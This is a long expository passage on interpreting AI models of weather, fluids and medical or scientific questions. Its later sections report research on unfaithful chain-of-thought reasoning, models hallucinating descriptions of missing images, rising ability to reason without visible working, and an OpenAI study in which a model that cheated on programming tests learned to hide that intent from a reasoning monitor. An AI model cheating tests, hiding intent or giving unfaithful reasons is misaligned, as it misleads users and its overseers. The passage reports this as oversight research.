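Weather models predict how the whole atmosphere will change, unlike co-folding models, which predict one structure at a time. Physicists have known the equations for moving air and water since the nineteenth century, and conventional forecasts solve approximate versions of them on a grid. A learned simulator isn't given these equations, but because physicists know them, researchers know which causal mechanism to look for in the network, as they do with orbits.

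### Stepping the atmosphere forward

As Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, most AI weather models repeat one operation,

state at time t + Δt = N(state at time t),

where N is a neural network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The state lists quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid. The network learns from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input, so 40 six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast.

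Google DeepMind's GraphCast starts from two weather states six hours apart, which show how the weather is changing, and maps them onto 40,962 points around the globe. Each of its 16 layers updates the activations at every point using messages from connected points, and the network then converts the result back into weather variables. Earlier states can also make up for missing measurements. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers can reconstruct unobserved variables from a long enough history.

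Errors accumulate from step to step, and some learned simulators eventually produce impossible values. Chandler (2026), in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*, describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that prevents this by building energy loss into the model, so that its predictions stay within limits.

Over one or two weeks, though, the best AI forecasts are now more accurate than those from physics-based models. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific). It produces an ensemble of 50 or more possible forecasts. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average five-day forecast put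 the storm 230 km from its true position, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It also predicted wind speeds three days ahead better than a specialised American model with a much finer grid. Adding it to the existing mix of wind forecasts improved the mix by about 6% on average. Beyond the first few days, the mix did better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physics-based models still contribute.

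WeatherNext Cyclones has run live since June 2025. Alet and colleagues report that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center received its forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic season and have begun using them to prepare official forecasts. Forecasters at other tropical cyclone centres have adopted them too.

### Sorting features by how much a fluid swirls

Walrus, a foundation model from the research group Polymathic AI, steps many kinds of simulation forward, including fluids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and got more than 20,000 features. To decide which to examine, they used enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirling in a fluid:

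enstrophy = ½ × sum of (vorticity² × area).

Vorticity is twice the rate at which a tiny paddle wheel would turn at a given point in the fluid. Enstrophy uses the square of vorticity, so opposite swirls don't cancel out. If two patches of fluid, each with an area of 1, have vorticities of 3 and −3, their total vorticity is zero, but their enstrophy is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another, under several settings. Some features recurred in similar roles, but only intermittently, and they did not cleanly match the standard ways physicists break down a flow. Walrus made some structures too diffuse and others too concentrated. The researchers linked part of these errors to changes in which features were active.

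The poor match may mean that Walrus doesn't use physicists' concepts, that it represents them in another layer, or that the autoencoder split one concept into many features. Enstrophy is also a fairly blunt guide to vortices, because layers that slide past one another in straight lines have vorticity even when there is no vortex. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald acknowledge the limits of using a single layer and a sparse autoencoder.

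### Steering a simulation

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, started from a concept instead of a list of features. They ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth ones, and recorded the activations in its last block of layers. After putting the activations on a common scale, they calculated

Δ = (average activations with vortices) − (average activations without them).

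This list of numbers gives a direction in the space of possible activations. To steer a new simulation, they added some of it to the activations a at every step:

new a = a + α × ‖a‖² × Δ / ‖Δ‖².

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and α sets the strength. Finally, they rescaled the result to the original length. As an invented example, let the averages be (2, 7) with vortices and (2, 2) without them, so Δ is (0, 5). If a is (3, 4), both lengths are 5, and an α of 0.4 adds (0, 2). The result, (3, 6), is about (2.2, 4.5) after rescaling. The activations point more towards "vortex" but have the same length as before.

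Subtracting the direction gradually removed two large vortices and left a smooth flow. This result alone was not convincing, because Walrus predicts the change at each step, and an intervention that cancelled the changes would also have kept the flow smooth. So the team added the direction to a smooth flow, and well-formed vortices appeared at an α of about 0.4 to 0.5. They also found a direction for diffusion by comparing fast-mixing fluids with slow-mixing ones. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between two fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary.

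These results are stronger evidence than a match between a feature and a physical quantity, because a network may not use the matching feature. In a steering experiment, researchers keep the network and input the same and change only the activations, so that change must have caused the new vortex. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) makes the same argument about models that generate video. The researchers used only videos of a ball rolling left, pushed the activations along the direction for "right", and counted how often the ball changed course. The direction had a causal effect in all three models they tested.

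Steering shows that a direction can produce vortices. It doesn't show that Walrus uses that direction when vortices form naturally, or that the new vortices obey the laws of physics. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus simulates a real disturbance or just makes the picture look more like a vortex. The second is a real concern because they intervened immediately before the network converts its activations into output. Two results suggest a real disturbance. The pressure and velocity changed along with the visible pattern, and in a simulation of colliding gases the extra swirls appeared along shock fronts, where real ones would be likely. But when the original flow was far from forming vortices, the steering had to be so strong that it badly distorted the pressure and velocity. The direction also turned moving spots into spirals in a chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices. Walrus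 may therefore represent rotating shapes in general rather than the forces that make a fluid rotate. One useful test would be to stop steering once a vortex has formed and compare what follows with a conventional simulation started from the same state.

The two Walrus studies are compatible. Fear and colleagues used labelled examples to find one direction that separates two kinds of flow. An autoencoder trained without those labels could easily spread the same difference across many features, much as the helix for numbers is spread over many neurons.

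### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

Researchers have matched a feature in a weather model to a phenomenon and have also altered that feature. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast's eighth layer. Feature 3243 detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not in GraphCast's data. GraphCast may have inferred the ice extent from the weather, but the features could also be following something else that varies with the seasons, and MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they showed only a correlation.

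The researchers then altered the cyclone feature in forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. At each of 40 steps, they multiplied the feature's strength by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the layer unchanged. Larger factors produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. The storm kept to roughly the same path and weakened over land, except at a factor of 1.5, when it grew out of control. Because multiplying zero gives zero, this method can strengthen a storm where the feature is already active but cannot create one elsewhere.

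MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered storms were physically consistent. Air circling a storm's centre should approximately obey

g × (slope of a pressure surface) = v²/r + f × v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude and describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. A pressure surface joins points with the same air pressure, and it dips towards the centre of the storm. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.050 + 0.0025 = 0.0525. The surface must therefore rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre away from the centre.

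When the researchers changed the feature moderately, the wind and pressure in GraphCast's forecast stayed close to this balance. That is better evidence of physical knowledge than a stronger wind alone, since the researchers did not specify how the two should change together. The knowledge may not be in the feature itself, because later layers may have corrected the altered forecast, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out. If so, those layers would have to represent how wind and pressure go together.

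An autoencoder retrained from a different random start may find different features. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore trained five autoencoders for each GraphCast layer and compared them with 205 cyclones (*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, 2026). In the eighth layer, the best feature's typical F1 score for a storm's position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Features differed between autoencoders, but information about position, strength and pressure was always spread over several features. In deeper layers, the best feature for position matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position. This is consistent with GraphCast moving the storm forward as it computes its six-hour prediction, although the team did not intervene to test this.

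### Disturbances unlike the training data

Another way to test a weather model is to give it an artificial situation with a known outcome. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a network trained on ERA5. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day. The model would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

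next state = N(state) − [N(average) − average].

If the state is the average, the right-hand side is also the average, so the state doesn't change. Any later movement therefore comes from the disturbance the researchers add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in training prevented this.

The effects spread at realistic speeds. In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure in one region of the middle atmosphere and left the air still. After an hour, air was moving towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had sped up to 10 metres per second and was turning to the right, and by six hours it was flowing almost around the low. The Earth's rotation should deflect wind this way in the northern hemisphere.

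In another experiment, the researchers added weak areas of low pressure to the summer Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa, a unit of air pressure) below normal did not intensify, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a disturbance that had grown before died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour, so the model responded correctly to its removal. Steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance in the winter Pacific also had realistic effects.

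A model that only looked up similar days would be unlikely to pass all these tests. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research, not with a physics-based model run on the same disturbances. The tests therefore show that the responses were qualitatively right, but not that their sizes were correct.

### Withholding the strongest hurricanes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. Stronger storms have lower central pressures, so they trained the model after removing every sample in which tropical sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the 1-to-5 hurricane scale. For comparison,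 they trained one version on the full data and another on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version.

They then forecast 20 Category 5 storms, defined as those with pressures below 970 hPa. With 51 slightly different starting states per storm, each version made 20 × 5 × 51 = 5,100 forecasts. The two versions trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without them, pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When that version started from a storm already stronger than those in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it predicted ordinary weather and storm paths about as well as the others, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

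The training data still included strong storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help, probably because they get their energy from temperature differences between air masses and their winds relate to pressure differently. But a version whose training data left out strong tropical storms from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, could predict many of the strong storms there. It seems to have applied what it learned about strong tropical storms in other oceans.

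Sun and colleagues also checked the balance between wind and pressure. FourCastNet did not reproduce it within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even when trained on all storms. The result for GraphCast was different, perhaps because the models differ. The missing balance is unlikely to explain the failure on strong storms, because the version trained on all the data also lacked it but predicted those storms much better.

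### How both results can be true

Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on unfamiliar situations with weather of familiar strength. The model had trained on real hurricanes of every category in ERA5, and the artificial ones started as weak disturbances. A network that has learned how wind, pressure and moisture affect one another over the usual range of values could handle a new arrangement of them. FourCastNet, however, had to predict storms stronger than any in its training data. The same physical equations govern Category 2 and Category 5 storms, but there is no particular reason to expect a network fitted to examples to remain accurate beyond the strongest one.

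So a test can fall outside the training data in at least two ways, by presenting a new arrangement or a new extreme, and a model may cope with the first but not the second. The two studies also used different models, and nobody has repeated Hakim and Masanam's tests on the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms. Repeating them would show whether that version handles weak disturbances normally and fails only as they approach the strengths missing from its training data.

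*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of the April 2024 flood in Dubai, when about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. Further training on altered data, and an analysis of which regions influenced the forecasts, suggested that the models had learned from those storms. The team found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms, but the clearest test, retraining GraphCast from scratch without the stronger ones, was too expensive.

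### New tests in 2026

Several studies in 2026 found that newer AI models do well on extremes. Part of the reason is that they produce ensembles. If tomorrow's peak temperature is equally likely to be 40 or 46 degrees, a network trained to minimise its squared error will predict 43 and miss a possible record. An ensemble can include both outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region. They attribute many of the earlier failures of AI models to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage for most variables, even beyond local records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusts for such differences between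 single forecasts and finds that GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, are the most informative in most settings.

The results are more mixed for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. FGN, which uses the same method as WeatherNext Cyclones, predicted the position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. It still underestimated the strongest winds, as ERA5 does. But once the researchers removed the differences in overall strength, FGN and another AI model, GenCast, reproduced how wind and pressure vary together.

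These studies show which forecast to trust in practice, but they don't overturn the withheld-hurricane result. Neither the three studies of extremes nor the cyclone test removed strong events from the training data, and a local record may be ordinary somewhere else, so the models may have trained on similar events from other places. WeatherNext Cyclones was deliberately trained on records of strong storms.

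The closest test to a repeat of the experiment involves rainfall. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates possible storms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Given the first part of each missing storm's rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm, StormGen produced many storms beyond the limit. This is evidence that the failure isn't universal. However, the limit applied to combinations of duration and peak intensity, so StormGen may have combined a duration and an intensity that appeared separately in its training data. It also needed the instruction to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one without being told it is coming.

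Researchers can also search for storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could help emergency planners, but no observations exist to check them against, so planners would need to confirm them with a physics-based model.

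### Missing physics that may improve forecasts

Hakim and Masanam used fairly large disturbances. With extremely small ones, AI weather models behave unlike the atmosphere. In a physics-based model, a tiny error grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads to larger ones, so reducing the starting error further brings less and less benefit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that standard AI weather models lack this effect, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Errors in these models still grow, but at a rate that does not depend on their initial size.

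The team also trained networks to predict weather backwards in time. One made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both results to the training data, which leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed something very like the butterfly effect and correctly failed when run backwards, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The pattern was the same when the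 team switched Pangu-Weather from 24-hour steps to one-hour steps. Errors grew more realistically, but useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This comparison is less clear because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds some error.

AI weather models thus resemble the orbit networks, which predicted better when they fitted ellipses than when they calculated forces. They can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions and their errors. Leaving out this part of the mechanism may help them forecast next week's weather better.

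## Medical and scientific questions: the steps inside a language model and the reasons it gives

A weather model returns only numbers, but a language model that answers a medical or scientific question can also write out its reasons. The same network generates these reasons, and they can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 in a sum, though it had not added the numbers that way. Researchers therefore need other evidence of what an answer depended on, and the simplest way to get some is to change the question and see whether the answer changes.

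### Medical questions without their images

Many medical exam questions combine a short case history with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, with and without the images, on multiple-choice questions of this kind from two collections, NEJM and JAMA. They also identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing would get 20% of these right.

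| Model | JAMA, with image → without | NEJM, with → without | 175 questions that need the image, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% → 83% | 81% → 68% | 66% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% → 75% | 80% → 65% | 67% → 37% |
| o3 | 85% → 83% | 81% → 67% | 62% → 38% |
| o4-mini | 80% → 78% | 76% → 66% | 59% → 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 69% | 67% → 37% | 46% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38% → 33% | 33% → 25% | not reported |

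The small drops in score on JAMA are weak evidence against the models, because clinicians who reviewed the collection judged the text sufficient to answer most of its questions. The 175 questions are a better test. Some ask little more than what the diagnosis is, yet four models did much better than guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would.

To find out where the extra marks came from, the team replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell with each replacement and reached 20% once all four wrong options had been replaced. The original set of options therefore contained the clue. The models may have memorised these questions, many of which are online. Or they may have chosen the option most like the others, a heuristic that often works because question writers tend to choose wrong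 answers that resemble the right one. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Shuffling the answer options had less effect. GPT-5's score without images fell from 38% to 32%, a difference of ten questions, and o4-mini's did not change. Gu and colleagues see the drop as a sign that models rely on where the answer appears in the list, but a drop of this size could be due to chance.

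In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The team interprets the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but accepts that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that the images often determined GPT-5's answers. If it had ignored them, it would have kept its old answers, and at most 17% of those would have been correct for the new images, far fewer than the 52% it got right.

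### Clues in the wording

Small differences in wording can also reveal the correct answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited questions from six medical image collections to remove such clues while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they removed differences in length between the options, by 4.8 points when they removed words about position, and by 3.5 points when they removed absolute or conspicuous wording. Wang and colleagues add that these drops don't mean models never use the images.

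The X-ray networks trained to detect COVID-19 used markers at the edge of the film, but a model can also do well on questions about X-rays without the images. In *Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University trained a small text-only language model on about 570,000 questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with, all of which had access to the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

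The Stanford team also tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six collections of questions about images and videos. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images or videos. This measure exaggerates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the six collections has only yes-or-no questions, so guessing at random would get about 50% of them right. A model that gets 70% right with the images would therefore keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy by guessing.

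Their proposed remedy has a similar flaw. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a collection about microscopy. But three models choosing at random among five options would between them get

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions right, so the method would discard about half of even a perfect collection. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. That isn't a fair measure of what it can see, because the method keeps only questions on which the text had led it to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that people should use the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

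*JMed48k* offers a more careful way to count. *JMed48k* (2026) gave 20 models questions from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, with and without the images, and sorted the questions into four groups. If p₁₀ is the share that a model gets right only with the image, and p₀₁ the share it gets right only without it, then

accuracy with images − accuracy without images = p₁₀ − p₀₁.

Suppose, as an invented example, that p₁₀ is 15% and p₀₁ is 10%. Removing the images then lowers accuracy by only 5 points, although it changes whether the model is right on a quarter of the questions. A small fall in accuracy is therefore possible even when the images have a large effect. It can also occur when they have no effect, which seems to be the case for models specialised in medicine, since those models did no better than chance on questions whose answer options appear only inside the image.

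Models depend more on images when the questions are better designed. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in its test with blank ones, the accuracy of all five models fell by roughly 25%. Their scores for reasoning quality fell by 30 to 51%, so the models sometimes found the right answer without the image but could justify it less often.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

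The Stanford team also wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray shows, and gave them to models without the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90 to 100% of the time.

When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from scans, heart traces and skin photographs that were missing, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result. Such a model could lead a clinic to send a healthy person for urgent treatment if an upload fails.

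Such a description looks the same as one based on a real image. The written reasons therefore cannot show whether the model used the image, but the network's activations might. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, labels those that probably did not depend on it, and trains probes to predict the label from the activations. Even a successful probe would not show what the model did with this information.

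### One diagnosis traced from symptoms to question

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph to trace the steps behind one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's medical answers. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. The question is which one further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

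In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate features for several conditions. Those for pre-eclampsia are the strongest, but others represent gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain in the same place. The pre-eclampsia features then activate features for other signs of the disease, such as visual problems and protein in the urine, and these lead to the answer.

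The researchers checked this by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became weaker, and the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits the next candidate in the graph, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

For this prompt, the model's answer depended on a diagnosis it had not written down. The intervention changed only the features for the diagnosis and left the words in the prompt the same. This is good evidence against a simpler mechanism, in which the model goes straight from the words "pregnant" and "high blood pressure" to visual disturbances because medical texts often mention them together.

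The graph doesn't show that language models generally diagnose patients this way. It covers one answer from one fairly small 2024 model, and the case is close to a textbook description. With an unusual patient, the model might use the direct association instead, or settle on the most common disease and ignore the symptoms that don't fit. The method also fails on most prompts, so the prompts it works on may be the simpler ones. The graph doesn't measure how often the model's diagnoses are right, either.

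It also does not show that the model represents the disease as a cause. Pre-eclampsia raises blood pressure and damages the kidneys, which then leak protein, but features that only recorded which signs appear together in textbooks would give the same graph. One test would be to add that the woman has had protein in her urine since childhood because of a kidney disease. The protein would then be much weaker evidence of pre-eclampsia. A model that represents causes should take that into account, whereas one that only matches lists of signs might not.

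### Prompts tuned for scientific reasoning

Another approach treats the instructions given to a model as a clue to how it reasons. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) let a program improve the instructions and then studied what it had added. They used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

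The program starts with one prompt and tries it on a sample of problems. A language model reads the failures, criticises the prompt and writes a new version. The program discards a prompt if another does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. Over many rounds, the prompts roughly doubled in length and changed from stating the task to guiding the model through it. They added warnings about Lean's formatting and specific tips, such as a standard test for whether a polynomial factorises.

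The team tuned the prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 and then tried them on three other models. They report percentages, all of which correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so each test apparently had 36 problems. These are the numbers correct with a step-by-step prompt that the researchers wrote by hand and with the tuned one:

| Model | Algebra, by hand → tuned | Science, by hand → tuned |
|---|---|---|
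| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 → 36 | 33 → 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 → 34 | 31 → 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 → 18 | 30 → 29 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the tuned prompts rely on heuristics that are specific to one model and don't transfer to others. These numbers hardly support that conclusion, because most of the differences are only one or two problems, and the largest gain over the handwritten prompt was for GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had almost no room to improve. The team calls the work preliminary and notes that another run of the program might produce different prompts.

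Even a clear result would not reveal the internal mechanism. A tip about polynomials may help because the model had not learned the fact, because it had learned the fact but would not have used it without the tip, or because a longer prompt leads to more careful work. Researchers would have to compare the model's activations with and without the tip to find out which explanation is right.

### Planting a hint and reading the reasons

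Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reports what the answer depended on. Researchers usually don't know what that was, so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted a hint to create a case where they would know.

Researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one option. Some hints were remarks, such as a statement that a professor favoured answer A. Others placed the answer in hidden data attached to the question, or came with a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched from another option to the hinted one. Because the hint was the only change, it had probably caused the switch. They counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned using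 the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, and some of those changes land on the hinted option by luck. To correct for this, let p be the chance that a model switches to the hinted option, q the chance that it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. A random switch to one particular option then has a chance of about q/(n − 2), so the share of switches that the hint really caused is

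α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p).

In an invented example with four options, p is 0.30 and q is 0.06. The chance of a lucky switch is 0.03, so α is 0.9. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 22.5% of the switches, the corrected score is 22.5% / 0.9 = 25%.

The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of general-knowledge and exam questions, and from GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's rate was 44% lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Further training that rewarded Claude only for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

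The main objection is that a model doesn't need to reason to follow a hint. It can read that the answer is A and write A, whatever reasoning it writes in between. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain those steps, and a reader could find them. Chen and colleagues accept that reasoning may be more informative on such problems. The lower scores on GPQA don't answer the objection, because copying a hint is as easy on a hard question as on an easy one.

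The objection limits what the test shows, but the explanations can still mislead people who rely on them. A chemist who reads several paragraphs of chemistry above an answer will assume that the answer came from the chemistry, when in most of these cases it came from a remark in the question. The model has to do the work somewhere to get a difficult derivation right, but it can also present a derivation that played no part in producing its answer.

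### Solving more without visible reasoning

How reassuring the objection is depends on how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. Researchers measure this by having models answer immediately and estimating how long a person would need to solve the same problems. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the human time needed for problems models can solve this way doubles roughly once a year, about half as fast as for software tasks that models complete with written reasoning. Most of the progress since GPT-4, released in 2023, has come from written reasoning. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the yearly doubling partly reflects what models know.

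According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about 6 minutes. An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at the rate Redwood Research found. The jump is large, but the comparison with Redwood's rate is rough because the two groups used different problems.

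OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links such gains to some changes in network design and to better base models, which predict ordinary text more accurately. If so, the ability will probably keep growing even if nobody tries to improve it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

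A model may now answer a fairly hard question correctly and give reasoning that it did not need. A 40-minute problem is much harder than using a hint or recalling a fact. The written reasoning might still describe the model's real steps, but scientists can no longer infer that it does.

Developers might try to improve a model's reasoning by training it directly on what it writes, but this can go wrong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they also penalised it for reasoning in which a second model found an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often. They therefore advise developers against putting strong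 training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

### Translating activations into text

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, so researchers can try to read its activations instead. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features that people must interpret, while newer tools describe the activations in sentences.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models, called oracles, that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input in place of ordinary tokens and add a plain-language question. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as which words came just before or after. They then test whether it can report information that appears nowhere in the input text, which it never had to do in training.

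An oracle can learn only from cases in which somebody knows the right answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that doesn't need such cases. Its two networks both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor reconstructs the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original. The researchers score the match in the same way as R² in the orbit studies, where 0 is the score for always returning the average activations and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

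This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of texts and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They also checked for a code by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

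The simplest way to check the explanations is to compare them with the text the model was reading. They often contain false details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was not consistent enough to identify the false claims.

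This check covers only claims about the text. It can't test claims about what the model is planning or expecting, so the team tested those by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, as in other steering experiments. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

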